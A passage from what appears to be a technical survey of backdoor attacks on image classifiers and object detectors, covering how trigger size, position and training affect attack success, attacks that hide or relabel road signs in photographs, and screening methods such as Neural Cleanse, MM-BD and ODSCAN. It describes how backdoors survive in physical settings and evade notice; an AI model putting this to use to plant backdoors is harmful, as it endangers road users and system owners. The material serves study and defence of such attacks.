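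The clean training data can also make a trigger less effective in some positions than in others. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* found that an object's success as a trigger depended critically on its position on the face. The paper attributes this to face-recognition networks being more sensitive to the centre of the face than to its edges. A network that has learned to ignore a region for its ordinary task may respond weakly to a trigger there.

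### Resized triggers in object detectors

The clearest test of size comes from Dunnett and colleagues. They examined Align, a disappearance attack from 2023 whose training images contain triggers of one fixed size, and a variant with triggers of random sizes. They tested both with triggers of the original size and with triggers scaled to the object. On COCO, the attack success rates in per cent were:

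| Object detector | One size in training: original / scaled | Random sizes in training: original / scaled |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 61.8 / 38.2 | 61.6 / 61.9 |
| FCOS | 56.0 / 33.4 | 53.1 / 55.2 |
| DINO | 50.7 / 32.2 | 78.2 / 79.9 |

Within each pair of numbers, the network stays the same and only the test trigger changes. The networks trained on one size lost between 37% and 40% of their attack success when the trigger was scaled. Scaled triggers are not simply harder to recognise, since the networks trained on random sizes did slightly better on them. The standard versions of Faster R-CNN and FCOS both have feature pyramids, so the tolerance of size came from varied training images rather than from the pyramid alone.

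In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar result with DETR, an object detector that combines a convolutional network with a transformer. They trained it with a trigger 50 pixels wide in 640 × 640-pixel images, then resized the trigger without moving its corner. When the trigger replaced the pixels beneath it, the attack success rate was 87% at the original size, about 70% at twice that size and below 10% at a fifth of it, where the network has fewer trigger pixels to work with.

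### Moved triggers in object detectors

For position, Dunnett and colleagues trained separate networks on the Mapillary signs, some with triggers in fixed places and others with triggers at random places on the sign. Each was tested with triggers placed as in its own training. The results for BadDet+, in per cent, were:

| Object detector | Disappearance, attack success: fixed / random | Misclassification, true detection rate: fixed / random |
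|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 93.8 / 83.7 | 6.8 / 17.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.9 / 89.4 | 4.1 / 9.1 |
| DINO | 97.8 / 92.3 | 2.0 / 5.4 |
| YOLOv5 | 93.0 / 87.1 | 7.5 / 14.0 |

The attack still works well with random trigger positions, but less well than with fixed ones. In the misclassification attack, randomizing the position at least roughly doubled the share of triggered signs that the network still detected as their correct class. The network can therefore fairly be described as approximately tolerant of trigger position, but not fully invariant to it.

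The ten-point difference for FCOS may be partly due to the particular trigger, which was a blue square in all these networks. When Dunnett and colleagues repeated the random-position experiment on FCOS with green, red, yellow and multicoloured squares, the attack success rate was between 93.0% and 96.3%, about as high as for the blue square in fixed positions. They don't report results for the other colours in fixed positions, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to position.

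Varying the trigger's position does not guarantee success either. UBA Box, another disappearance attack in the same comparison, reached 59.0% on FCOS with fixed positions but only 27.5% with random ones. BadDet+ was tested on the same architecture with the same variation in triggers, so the difference between the two attacks must come from how firmly each implanted its backdoor.

None of these networks was trained with the trigger in one place and then tested with it in another. Liu and colleagues tested this by training DETR to label every object as a person when the trigger was in the top left corner of the image, then trying the trigger at positions 50 pixels apart across the image. The attack success rate was 85.2% in the corner but averaged 4.5% over all positions. For a network trained with varied triggers, the rate was 84.7% in the corner and averaged 82.6% over all positions.

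The attack sometimes worked a short distance from the training position. In a preliminary experiment with a smaller version of DETR, its success rate averaged 12.8% over the nearest 80 × 80 pixels for a trigger 10 pixels wide and 51.3% for one 50 pixels wide. The wider trigger may have done better partly because it still overlaps its old position after a small move.

These results agree with those of Li and colleagues, but they are weaker evidence about convolution. DETR's transformer is given each feature's position explicitly, so there is no reason to expect the whole network to be invariant to position. The varied triggers were also photographs of a mug that varied in angle and size as well as position, so the improvement can't be attributed to varied positions alone.

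### Separating architecture from training

The existing experiments mostly vary the training and keep the architecture fixed. They show that ordinary networks become tolerant when trained on varied triggers, but not how much the architecture contributes. To measure that, researchers would have to vary both.

Azulay and Weiss built one of the networks this would require. It never skips pixels, and on CIFAR-10 it was perfectly invariant to shifts of small images on a black background. Its accuracy (80%) was about the same as that of a similar network with strides. To test triggers, it would also need padding that does not reveal position, as Kayhan and van Gemert propose, and late features that each depend on only a small part of the image. Otherwise the network could still learn where the trigger lies relative to the object.

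Researchers could train a translation-invariant network and an ordinary one in two ways, with the trigger always in one position and with it in random positions, using the same number of altered images. They should keep the trigger away from the edge and then test every network with the trigger at every position. If the architecture provides the tolerance, a backdoor learned at one position should work everywhere in the invariant network but fail at new positions in the ordinary one. If it fails at new positions in both, the invariant architecture is not enough, and the network needs training with the trigger in varied positions.

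Researchers should also train two versions of each network, one on randomly shifted clean images and one on unshifted clean images. If a trigger that stayed in one position during training works elsewhere only in the first version, the network has transferred a tolerance learned from ordinary objects, as in the experiments of Biscione and Bowers. For size, the counterpart of the invariant network would apply the same filters to several resized copies of each image and pool the results. Researchers should record the trigger's contribution $t$ as well as the attack success rate at every position and size, because a network can give the attacker's answer everywhere while using different features in different places.

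## Do findings on classifiers hold for object detectors?

Most evidence so far about how networks represent triggers comes from image classifiers. *ODPure* (2026) points out that backdoored object detectors can fail in ways that classifiers cannot, for example by drawing a box where there is no object. Detectors also make many predictions per image, so a trigger that would completely control a classifier's output may only partly control a detector's.

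### Several predictions for one object

Object detectors typically predict several overlapping boxes for each object and then remove the duplicates. This step, called non-maximum suppression, keeps the highest-scoring box of a class and discards other boxes that overlap it too much. *End-to-End Object Detection with Fully Convolutional Network* (2020) reports that removing this step lowers mAP by 28.4 points for FCOS, a convolutional detector that predicts boxes at every position of its feature maps.

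The step normally treats each class separately. PyTorch's *batched_nms*, a function from a widely used software library, never removes a box for overlapping one of another class. Suppose three boxes cover the same triggered stop sign:

| | "Stop" score | "Speed limit" score |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Box 2 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Box 3 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

If the network accepts scores above 0.5, it discards box 2 as a duplicate of box 1, because both are speed-limit boxes. It keeps box 3 because that is the only stop-sign box. The output then contains a speed-limit sign and a stop sign in the same place, so the network still detects the stop sign even though the backdoor has changed two of the three predictions. To hide the sign completely, the trigger would have to bring all six scores below 0.5.

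A single prediction can also produce two labels. FCOS, DINO and YOLOv5 score each class independently rather than dividing one probability among them. In the two small networks described earlier, a sticker raised the "speed limit" score of a stop sign from 1 to 5 and left its "stop" score at 3. A classifier picks the higher score, but an object detector that accepts every class with a score above 2 would report both labels. According to MMYOLO's *Algorithm principles and implementation with YOLOv5*, a guide to one version of YOLOv5, the software allows two labels per prediction during evaluation but not in practical use. A study could therefore count duplicates that a user would never see. *Phantom* reports that a backdoor can also work through the removal step.

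### A new label beside the old one

Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *BadDet*, measured misclassification by the average precision of the target class on triggered images. This figure covers only the target class, so extra boxes with the true class do not lower it. Chan, Dong and colleagues also scored the predictions against the original labels, which helps to reveal any remaining true-class boxes but does not count them. Dunnett and colleagues added a direct measure, the true detection rate, which is the share of triggered objects that the network still detects under their correct class.

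They compared the BadDet misclassification attack, which only alters data, with their own BadDet+, in which training also penalises the network for recognising the true class of a triggered object. On COCO, the results in per cent were:

| Object detector | BadDet: attack success / true detection | BadDet+: attack success / true detection |
|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 99.5 / 75.9 | 99.3 / 2.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 99.5 / 44.7 | 99.5 / 3.2 |
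| DINO | 99.3 / 58.3 | 97.3 / 1.5 |

The older attack's success rate is about the same as the newer one's or slightly higher. On FCOS, however, its two rates add up to more than 175%, so at least 75% of the triggered objects received both the true label and the attacker's. An attack success rate of 99% in a classifier means that the true class lost on 99% of triggered images, but an object detector with the same rate may still recognise most of the objects.

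The low true detection rates of BadDet+ can't be due to the trigger covering the objects. BadDet used the same blue square, placed in the same way, and the networks it attacked still recognised many of the objects behind it.

### Matching predictions to objects

During training, a matching rule decides which predictions are responsible for each true object. Under many-to-one matching, several overlapping predictions learn to detect the same object, while under one-to-one matching only one does and the others learn to predict background. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes for End-to-End Object Detection?*, identify many-to-one matching as the cause of duplicate predictions. They also found that one-to-one matching prevents duplicates only if the rule considers the predicted classes as well as the positions of the boxes.

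Dunnett and colleagues use this distinction to explain when BadDet leaves the true class in place. Under one-to-one matching, they argue, the false label acts on a single prediction, so training pushes hard against the true class. Under many-to-one matching, the pressure is spread over several predictions, and one of them can keep the true class at little cost. They place DINO and YOLOv5 in the one-to-one group, and FCOS and Faster R-CNN in the many-to-one group. The true detection rates for BadDet, in per cent, were:

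| Object detector | COCO | Traffic signs, fixed trigger position | Traffic signs, random position |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 75.9 | 34.5 | 67.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 44.7 | 85.7 | 97.9 |
| DINO | 58.3 | 5.8 | 14.4 |
| YOLOv5 | – | 3.1 | 7.6 |

The traffic-sign results fit this grouping, but the COCO results do not, because there DINO kept the true class more often than Faster R-CNN.

YOLOv5 also appears to be in the wrong group. Ultralytics, its developer, states in *YOLOv5 Architecture* that training can assign one true box to more than one anchor. Anchors are the template boxes from which the network starts. In a worked example from MMYOLO, an object matches two anchors at three positions each, so six predictions are responsible for it. YOLOv5 therefore uses many-to-one matching, yet it had the lowest true detection rates.

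Dunnett and colleagues' second explanation, the classification loss, fits YOLOv5 better. YOLOv5 uses ordinary cross-entropy, which penalises even a moderate score for a class that the label excludes. FCOS and DINO use focal loss, which gives less weight to predictions that are already nearly right. In its usual form, focal loss multiplies the penalty for an excluded class with score $p$ by $p^2$, apart from a constant factor, so a leftover "stop" score of 0.3 on a sign falsely labelled "speed limit" counts only 9% as much. This may be why YOLOv5 suppresses the true class so well, but it doesn't explain DINO's low rates on traffic signs, since DINO also uses focal loss.

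Neither explanation accounts for the tenfold difference between DINO's results on the two datasets. The amount of poisoned data also matters. With more poisoned examples, DINO and YOLOv5 could get rid of the duplicates, while FCOS and Faster R-CNN kept some at every poisoning fraction that Dunnett and colleagues tried. The matching rule may well contribute, but a proper test would compare networks that differ only in that rule.

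### Making an object disappear

The background class creates a different difficulty for disappearance attacks. The altered examples train the network to classify triggered objects as background, but nearly all of an object detector's predictions are background anyway. Dunnett and colleagues argue that the few predictions on triggered objects therefore have little influence on training, and conclude that a disappearance attack is effective only if the attacker controls the training.

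Their results support this conclusion for only three of the four networks, so it is too general. On traffic signs with fixed trigger positions, UBA Box, which only alters data, hid 4.2% of triggered signs from Faster R-CNN, 59.0% from FCOS and 65.1% from YOLOv5. But it hid 94.4% from DINO, close to the 97.8% of BadDet+, and lowered DINO's clean mAP by 3.0 points, compared with 6.1 for BadDet+.

Earlier work made disappearance look easier because it often used mAP on triggered images as the measure, on the assumption that a low score means the objects have gone. Dunnett and colleagues tested this assumption with UBA, an earlier version of UBA Box, on COCO:

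| Object detector | UBA: mAP on triggered images / objects missed (%) | BadDet+: mAP on triggered images / objects missed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 4.89 / 28.7 | 0.26 / 97.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 3.75 / 44.4 | 0.07 / 98.5 |
| DINO | 0.19 / 97.9 | 0.86 / 97.6 |

With UBA, FCOS had an mAP below 5 on triggered images but still detected 71% of the triggered objects with the correct class. Dunnett and colleagues inspected the output and found many duplicates and "phantom" boxes near the objects.

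Suppose, for example, that a network finds all ten stop signs in a test set but also draws nine wrong boxes beside each one, all with higher confidence than the right box. At any point in the list of boxes ranked by confidence, at most a tenth of the boxes so far are correct. The average precision for stop signs is then no more than 10%, even though the network found every sign. Inaccurate boxes also lower mAP when it is averaged over several IoU thresholds, because a box with an IoU of 0.6 counts as correct at the lower thresholds and as wrong at the higher ones.

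Part of the gap for FCOS may also come from a difference in the test images. In the mAP test, every object in an image carries a trigger, while missed objects are counted in images with one triggered object each. If triggers affect neighbouring objects, the two tests would give different results even with a perfect measure.

The count of missed objects is also imperfect because it includes every triggered object that the network no longer detects under its true class. A stop sign labeled as a bicycle would therefore count as having disappeared. To show that an object goes entirely undetected, a study should also report how often the network draws a box of any class around it.

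### Who would notice the loss of clean performance?

In the COCO disappearance test, BadDet+ lowered DINO's clean mAP by six points, which is 12% of its score, while FCOS lost only 3%. The abstract of *BadDet+* nevertheless states that the attack preserves clean performance. In the text, Dunnett and colleagues claim only that BadDet+ lowers mAP no more than earlier attacks do. This is roughly right, though in the misclassification tests DINO lost 1.4 points more with BadDet+ than with BadDet.

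DINO might be more sensitive because it uses a transformer, but convolutional networks can lose as much. YOLOv5, which is convolutional, lost 6.1 points to the disappearance attack on traffic signs with random trigger positions. DINO lost at least 4.3 points to every attack in the COCO comparison. Researchers could measure how much of that loss comes from retraining alone by taking a DINO model that has no backdoor and retraining it in the same way on clean images.

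A user who has no clean copy of the network may still find a published score if the network is standard and the dataset is public. PyTorch's *fcos_resnet50_fpn* page lists a mAP of 39.2 for FCOS on COCO, so a user who measured 38.0, the score of the backdoored version, could see that the score is low. But a slightly different training recipe could also lower the score by that much. A company that pays someone to train an object detector on its own photographs has no published score for comparison.

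Even the six-point loss on DINO might not arouse suspicion, because the backdoored DINO still scored 5.2 points higher than a clean FCOS and 7.4 points higher than a clean Faster R-CNN. In the setting of Gu and colleagues, where the user fixes a minimum score in advance, the backdoored DINO would meet any minimum that either of those clean networks could meet.

A backdoor can also change a detector's behaviour on clean images in ways that mAP does not reveal. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined detectors' predictions on clean images before duplicate removal. In networks without a backdoor, each class's share of the predictions was close to its share of the training objects. The shares usually differed more in backdoored networks, all of which had a clean mAP above 60 at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Misclassification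 attacks increased the target class's share, and BadDet's disappearance attack reduced the share of the class it was meant to hide.

As in the Gaussian model of Seddik and Seddik, the increase for the target class may come from the false labels rather than the trigger. The shift was clearer for some attacks than for others. In the main experiments, a randomly chosen backdoored network showed a larger shift than a randomly chosen honest one with a probability between 0.91 and 1.00. In further tests with three attacks from *BadDet* and two more architectures, that probability averaged 0.87. Most of the attacks in the main experiments disrupted the whole scene, and the tests did not include BadDet+. A user can notice the shift without an honest copy of the network but needs the class frequencies of the training data, which someone who receives only the weights may not have.

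### From digital triggers to photographed signs

Gu and colleagues tested their backdoored object detector on one photograph of a real stop sign. Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*, ran a much larger test with videos from moving cars and drones. Their backdoors made detectors label, for example, stop, give-way and other road signs as 110 km/h signs. They found that poisoning with digitally edited images, which works on classifiers, did not produce effective attacks on object detectors in the real world. They then developed an attack called Morphing, which worked in their tests.

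Dunnett and colleagues trained networks on street photographs with digitally added blue squares. They tested the networks on images with these digital triggers and on this earlier work's photographs of real signs with real triggers. With BadDet+ and fixed trigger positions, the misclassification attack still produced the target class on 85.2% of the signs with real triggers for FCOS, 89.8% for Faster R-CNN, 81.5% for DINO and 67.7% for YOLOv5. With digital triggers, the rates were between 92.0% and 97.8%.

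To compare the two types of attack directly, one can ask how often the network failed to detect the sign under its true class. For a disappearance attack this is the attack success rate, and for a misclassification attack it is 100% minus the true detection rate. In per cent:

| Object detector | Digital triggers: misclassification / disappearance | Photographed triggers: misclassification / disappearance |
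|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 93.2 / 93.8 | 55.6 / 59.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 95.9 / 94.9 | 73.2 / 62.0 |
| DINO | 98.0 / 97.8 | 81.5 / 85.2 |
| YOLOv5 | 92.5 / 93.0 | 69.1 / 65.6 |

With digital triggers, the rates at which the two attacks suppressed the true class differed by no more than about one percentage point on every network. This fits Dunnett and colleagues' argument that disappearance is misclassification as background. With photographed triggers, both attacks suppressed the true class less often. On FCOS, at least 29% of the photographed signs in the misclassification test received both the true and the target label. Adding the target class therefore transferred to real signs better than removing the true class did.

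At least on Faster R-CNN, the photographs were probably not hard enough to explain many of the missing detections. Dunnett and colleagues trained that network with UBA, an attack that failed almost completely on it, and the network missed only about 0.5% of the photographed signs with triggers.

The distinction between adding a label and removing one also helps to reconcile these results with those of Doan and colleagues. On Faster R-CNN, the older BadDet attack added the target class on 94.1% of photographed signs, although it used only digital poisoning. By that measure the attack carried over to the real world, but it rarely removed the true label, since the network still detected 99.0% of the signs under their true class. Doan and colleagues' videos were probably also harder, because they came from moving cameras. The Morphing attack did less well in the tests of Dunnett and colleagues,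 who had adapted its disappearance version to hide any kind of sign.

Viewing distance and angle also affect how well a trigger works. *Detector Collapse* (2024) tested physical triggers from 1 to 5 metres away and at angles between 15° and 165°. The success rate of a fixed pattern fell considerably as angle and distance changed, but that of a real basketball stayed high after training with varied images. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks* (2025) used clothes such as T-shirts to hide people from detectors and reports success rates near 100% in most videos, with no visible loss of clean accuracy. It also found that detectors that first propose regions and then classify them, such as Faster R-CNN, were more resistant when the attacker could only alter data. UBA Box's 4.2% success rate on Faster R-CNN is consistent with this.

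### What the outputs imply about features

When a network labels a triggered stop sign as both a stop sign and the attacker's target class, it must have kept some information about the original class, as Ahlers and colleagues found in classifiers. In an object detector, however, the two labels may come from different regions, each with its own feature vector. One region's features may contain both the stop sign and the trigger, or the trigger may have changed some regions and barely affected others. The final boxes alone don't show which of these happened.

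Disappearance is no more informative. Take the honest small network from earlier, which gives a clean stop sign the features (3, 1, 0), a "stop" score of 3 and a "speed limit" score of 1, and suppose that it reports any class with a score above 2. The sticker could hide the sign in two ways:

| | Features with sticker | Weights for "stop" | "Stop" score | "Speed limit" score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
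| Separate trigger feature | (3, 1, 2) | (1, 0, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| Weakened stop-sign feature | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |

The network misses the stop sign with identical scores in both rows. In the first row, the trigger has its own direction, and the features still contain all the information about the sign. In the second, the trigger has no direction of its own and has erased part of the evidence for the sign. BadDet+'s high success rates could occur in either case, so they do not confirm that the attack acts in a trigger-specific subspace.

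Chan and colleagues showed that a single trigger in the corner of an image can change the labels of all the objects in it. Faster R-CNN computes a region's class scores from that region's feature vector, so the trigger must have changed the features of objects some distance away. Researchers studying how object detectors represent triggers therefore can't examine only the region that contains the trigger.

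Direct measurements are still scarce, and Gu and colleagues compared only average activations. Researchers could record the feature vectors of all regions that overlap an object, with and without the trigger, and check whether the trigger shifts them in the same direction. For a misclassification attack, they could measure how much this shift overlaps with the features of the target class. For a disappearance attack, they could subtract the average shift and see whether the network detects the object again. If it does, the features still contained the information about the object. Otherwise, the trigger may have erased that information, or its effect may vary too much between regions for subtracting one average to undo it.

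## Can a network be screened without knowing the trigger?

The feature measurements described so far require adding the trigger to an image and comparing the network's features with and without it. A user who downloads a network has only its weights and perhaps a few clean images. Most screening methods for this situation treat each class as a possible target, calculate a number for it, and report a backdoor if one class stands out from the rest. The number differs between methods, depending on what each assumes about how planted triggers differ from ordinary image content.

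### Neural Cleanse and the smallest pattern

Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, assumes that a trigger is a shortcut. A small sticker is enough to send any image to the target class, whereas sending arbitrary images to some other class should take a much larger change. For each class $t$, the method searches for a pattern $p$ and a mask $m$, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Pasting the pattern onto a clean image $x$ gives

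$$(1-m)\odot x + m\odot p.$$

As Yang and colleagues describe it, the search adjusts $m$ and $p$ to make the network assign as many of these images as possible to $t$ while keeping the mask small. The mask's size $s$ is the sum of its entries.

*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) explains the next step, which compares the smallest mask with the others through an anomaly index:

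$$\text{index} = \frac{|s_{\min} - \operatorname{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}.$$

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the sizes from their median. The constant makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation. The method reports a backdoor when the index exceeds 2.

Suppose the masks for ten classes have sizes 12, 52, 55, 58, 60, 61, 63, 64, 66 and 70. The median is 60.5, the MAD is 4.5, and the index for the first class is 48.5/6.67, or 7.3, which makes that class clearly suspicious. When the sizes lie close together, however, even a modest difference can trigger an alarm. If the first mask had size 46, not much smaller than 52, the index would be 2.2 and the method would still report a backdoor.

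About 95% of a bell curve lies within two standard deviations of its middle, so a given class of a clean network would have an index above 2 only about 5% of the time. *Towards A Critical Evaluation* misreads this threshold when it states that a network with an index above 2 is more than 95% likely to be backdoored. The 95% figure also ignores the number of classes. Since 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations below the middle, the chance that at least one of ten independent classes has a mask that small is $1 - 0.977^{10}$, or 21%. With the 43 classes of the German traffic signs, it is 63%. When Yang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse with its default settings on clean networks, it raised a false alarm in 28% of runs on CIFAR-10, 38% on the traffic signs and 90% on a 40-class part of TinyImageNet.

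Neural Cleanse requires the trigger to be strong for its size, but the trigger does not need a subspace of its own. The method should therefore work on both of the earlier example networks, because the same small sticker changes the prediction in network A, where it has its own feature, and in network B, where it uses the speed-limit feature. The requirement is close to the assumption of Khaddaj and colleagues that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, and it has the same weakness. A small natural pattern that strongly favours one class, such as the tennis ball in ImageNet, could also raise an alarm.

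### MM-BD and the largest margin

A small mask cannot cover a trigger that warps the whole picture or spreads a faint pattern over it. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, therefore looked for signs of the backdoor in the class scores instead of the pixels. For each class, they computed the largest margin over the other classes that any image can reach.

They expect the target class to reach an unusually large margin because the trigger looks much the same in every altered training image, while birds, for example, vary in species, pose and lighting. The network sees the trigger repeated many times and overfits to it. They support this with a calculation for linear scores. Suppose training has given every training image a margin of at least $\tau$. For a clean image $x$ of source class $s$, and for the same image with trigger $v$ and the false label $t$, this means

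$$(w_s - w_t)\cdot x \ge \tau, \qquad (w_t - w_s)\cdot (x + v) \ge \tau.$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $(w_t - w_s)\cdot v \ge 2\tau$. The trigger has to cancel the source class's lead and build an equal lead for the target class.

Wang, Xiang and colleagues conclude from this that the guaranteed margin of the target class is $2\tau$, twice that of ordinary images. But these are lower bounds, so the calculation allows an image of some other class to reach a margin of $5\tau$. The argument makes a large target margin plausible, but the rest of the evidence has to come from experiments.

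The procedure has four steps:

1. For each class, start from random pixel values and change them step by step to increase the margin. Repeat this from 30 starting points and keep the largest result.
2. Set aside the class with the largest margin, $r_{\max}$, and fit a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the margins of the others.
3. Read off $H$, the probability that a value drawn from this curve lies below $r_{\max}$.
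4. With $K$ classes, calculate $1 - H^{K-1}$ and report a backdoor if the result is below 0.05.

The exponent adjusts for the number of classes, unlike the threshold in Neural Cleanse. With ten classes, a margin larger than 99% of the fitted distribution gives 0.086 and the network passes, while a margin larger than 99.5% gives 0.044 and raises an alarm. The procedure needs no clean images.

Wang, Xiang and colleagues compared their method with six earlier ones. One of these, PT-RED, looks for the smallest change that, when added to images' pixel values, makes the network assign them to a given class. The table gives results, in per cent, on CIFAR-10 for attacks that send images from every other class to the target class. A detection counts only if the method also names the right target class.

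| | False alarms | Patch | Single pixel | Faint chessboard | Blended patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 43 | 97 | 37 | 100 | 33 |
| PT-RED | 23 | 13 | 100 | 97 | 63 |
| MM-BD | 13 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 100 |

Neural Cleanse and PT-RED each do well on the kind of trigger they assume and can fail on others, though Neural Cleanse also detected the chessboard trigger. MM-BD assumes nothing about the trigger's appearance and did well on all four. It was also faster, averaging 27 seconds per CIFAR-10 network, compared with 308 for Neural Cleanse.

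Across the study's four datasets, MM-BD flagged 7 of 100 clean networks, close to the 5% that its threshold should give. In later tests by Yang and colleagues, it flagged between 14% and 24% of clean networks. Part of the excess may arise because the second step fits a curve without the largest value, which makes that value look more extreme than it is.

MM-BD works best on strong backdoors. In a series of label-consistent attacks, the attack success rate rose from 11% to 65%, 88% and 94% as the share of altered images grew. MM-BD detected 1, 6, 8 and 10 of the ten networks at these respective rates. Missing a backdoor that works on 11% of images may be tolerable, but one that works on 65% is a serious fault, and MM-BD missed four of the ten networks at that rate.

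Like Neural Cleanse, MM-BD relies on the trigger being unusually strong, but it measures strength by the class scores. Wang, Xiang and colleagues concede that a class whose natural features hardly vary can produce an "intrinsic" backdoor that is hard to distinguish from a planted one, and they call ruling out such cases an open problem. A training set with very unequal class sizes could cause false alarms in the same way.

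### Suppressing the class's own features

Both the trigger and the features that ordinary members of the class share contribute to the target class's margin. In other classes, only the shared features contribute. If trucks are very easy to recognise, the class "truck" can have a larger margin than the target class of a weak backdoor. Class subspace orthogonalization, the method of Yang and colleagues, removes the contribution of the shared features before comparing the classes.

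They derive the idea for linear scores $w_k \cdot y$, where $y$ is a feature vector. For every class except the target, they assume that the weights are a sum of the class's own training vectors with non-negative coefficients:

$$w_k = \sum_i \gamma_i\, y_i^{(k)}.$$

The target class's weights were also trained on triggered examples, so they contain an extra term $\alpha b$, where $b$ is a triggered example that is not a combination of the class's clean vectors.

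Without suppression, the largest score that a vector of length 1 can reach for class $k$ is the length of $w_k$, which may be large for any class. Now allow only vectors $y$ at right angles to all of the class's own training vectors. For a non-target class,

$$w_k\cdot y = \sum_i \gamma_i\, (y_i^{(k)}\cdot y) = 0,$$

so its score is exactly zero. For the target class, everything vanishes except the part of $\alpha b$ that lies outside the span of the clean vectors. Calling this part $b_\perp$, the largest score is $\|b_\perp\|$, which is positive. The target class is then the only one with a score above zero.

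This result is idealized, because the assumption about the weights seldom holds. Yang and colleagues say it holds for a multi-class support vector machine or perceptron, two standard linear classifiers. But when such a classifier confuses two classes during training, it adds the example to the weights of the right class and subtracts it from those of the wrong one. The weights of each class therefore contain vectors from other classes, and suppression leaves some of their score in place. When a triggered stop sign is labeled "speed limit", the subtraction also puts the trigger into the weights for "stop". The derivation also requires some directions to lie outside the span of the class's own features. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class and 3,072 values per image, so in pixel space the images of one class could span every direction and leave no vector to search.

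The two small networks show what the method can be expected to find. Each class has one clean vector, (3, 1, 0) for stop signs and (1, 3, 0) for speed-limit signs. The largest scores for vectors of length 1 are:

| | "Stop" | "Speed limit" | "Stop", suppressed | "Speed limit", suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1.00 | 2.24 | 0.32 | 2.02 |
| Network B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The suppressed scores for "stop" are not zero because the weights (1, 0, 0) do not point in exactly the same direction as (3, 1, 0). In network A, suppression still raises the ratio between the two classes from 2.2 to 6.4. In network B, no class stands out, because the trigger works through the feature that the method suppresses. Unlike Neural Cleanse and MM-BD, class subspace orthogonalization therefore depends on the subspace view.

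For deep networks, Yang and colleagues replace the strict condition with a penalty. They search for an image that has a large margin but whose features in the last convolutional layer overlap little with those of the class. They measure the overlap with a mask learned from ten clean images per class, the same kind they used to compare eight attacks. The penalty can also be added to Neural Cleanse, PT-RED and other methods.

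### Results with few altered images

Yang and colleagues tested the methods under difficult conditions, altering only about as many training images as each attack needed to work. For the patch trigger on CIFAR-10, they altered 0.1% of the training set. The table gives CIFAR-10 detection rates in per cent. In the last two columns, the trigger was meant to work on only one source class.

| | Neural Cleanse | MM-BD | MM-BD with suppression | One source: MM-BD | One source: with suppression |
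|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 28 | 14 | 4 | 14 | 4 |
| Small patch | 90 | 82 | 92 | 66 | 96 |
| Faint chessboard | 100 | 100 | 100 | 32 | 78 |
| Single pixel | 100 | 100 | 100 | 68 | 100 |
| Blended patch | 82 | 98 | 100 | 52 | 84 |
| Warping | 26 | 90 | 88 | 0 | 20 |
| Input-aware | 44 | 76 | 84 | 10 | 48 |
| Label-consistent | 0 | 30 | 76 | – | – |
| Bpp | 0 | 0 | 36 | 0 | 36 |

Suppression raised most detection rates and also lowered false alarms, whereas changing the threshold alone could not do both. False alarms fell from 24% to 14% on the German traffic signs and from 22% to 12% on TinyImageNet. Backdoors with a single source class benefited most, but the best method still missed four out of five warping backdoors of that kind.

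These results also test the subspace view. The input-aware and Bpp triggers share many features with the target class, so suppressing those features should have made the attacks harder to find. Instead, detection rose from 76% to 84% for the input-aware attack and from 0% to 36% for Bpp. Enough of the signal may have survived because the penalty only discourages overlap and the input-aware attack also seems to create its own shortcut. Bpp was still the hardest attack to find on CIFAR-10 when every class was a source.

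The percentages are less precise than they look because they are based on few networks. Yang and colleagues trained ten clean networks per dataset and ten backdoored ones per attack, and ran each method five times on each network. The repeated runs show how much the random starting point matters, but they don't increase the number of networks tested. If a method flagged none of ten clean networks, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

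Other methods did much worse here than in their first publications. UNICORN, which searches simultaneously for the trigger and for how it alters the image, originally found 95% of patch backdoors when 5% of the data was poisoned. Here it found 54% and raised false alarms on 48% of clean networks. BTI-DBF, in its original form, flagged every network as backdoored, including the clean ones.

### Separating planted triggers from natural ones

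A search can also turn up a pattern that works only because two classes are alike. Reese and colleagues, in the TrojAI report, describe a method called Ex-Ray that tries to filter out such patterns after another method has found them. It first looks for the smallest group of neurons that distinguishes the two classes. Swapping these neurons' activations between images of the two classes should also swap the network's predictions. The method then finds the neurons that the suspicious pattern acts through. If the two groups largely overlap, it treats the pattern as natural.

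Adding this step improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25% and that of ABS, another method, by 17% to 41%. The gain is evidence that many planted triggers act through different neurons from the ones that separate the classes, as the subspace view predicts. But the step would fail on network B, where the sticker acts through the speed-limit feature, because Ex-Ray would misclassify the planted trigger as a natural resemblance.

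### Screening object detectors

Screening an object detector takes much more work than screening a classifier, because the trigger may turn one class of object into any other and every image yields many overlapping boxes. Reese and colleagues report that existing methods for classifiers, including Neural Cleanse, took about 50 hours per network on average, while the TrojAI test rules allowed ten minutes.

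ODSCAN, developed by one of the TrojAI teams, shortens the search in stages. It first uses a few clean images to select the pairs of original and target class that look most suspicious. For each pair, it places a candidate trigger near an object of the original class and adjusts the trigger for a few steps to shift the predictions for all the boxes towards the target class. It then continues with only the boxes that respond most strongly. The search also restricts the trigger to polygons, because a physical trigger is usually a patch attached to an object.

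The last step has to separate planted triggers from patches that happen to fool a clean network. Such patches can succeed more than half the time. The search seldom recovers a planted trigger's exact pattern, so the triggers it reconstructs often succeed only 50% to 70% of the time. Because these success rates overlap, ODSCAN also considers how confident the network is about the changed boxes.

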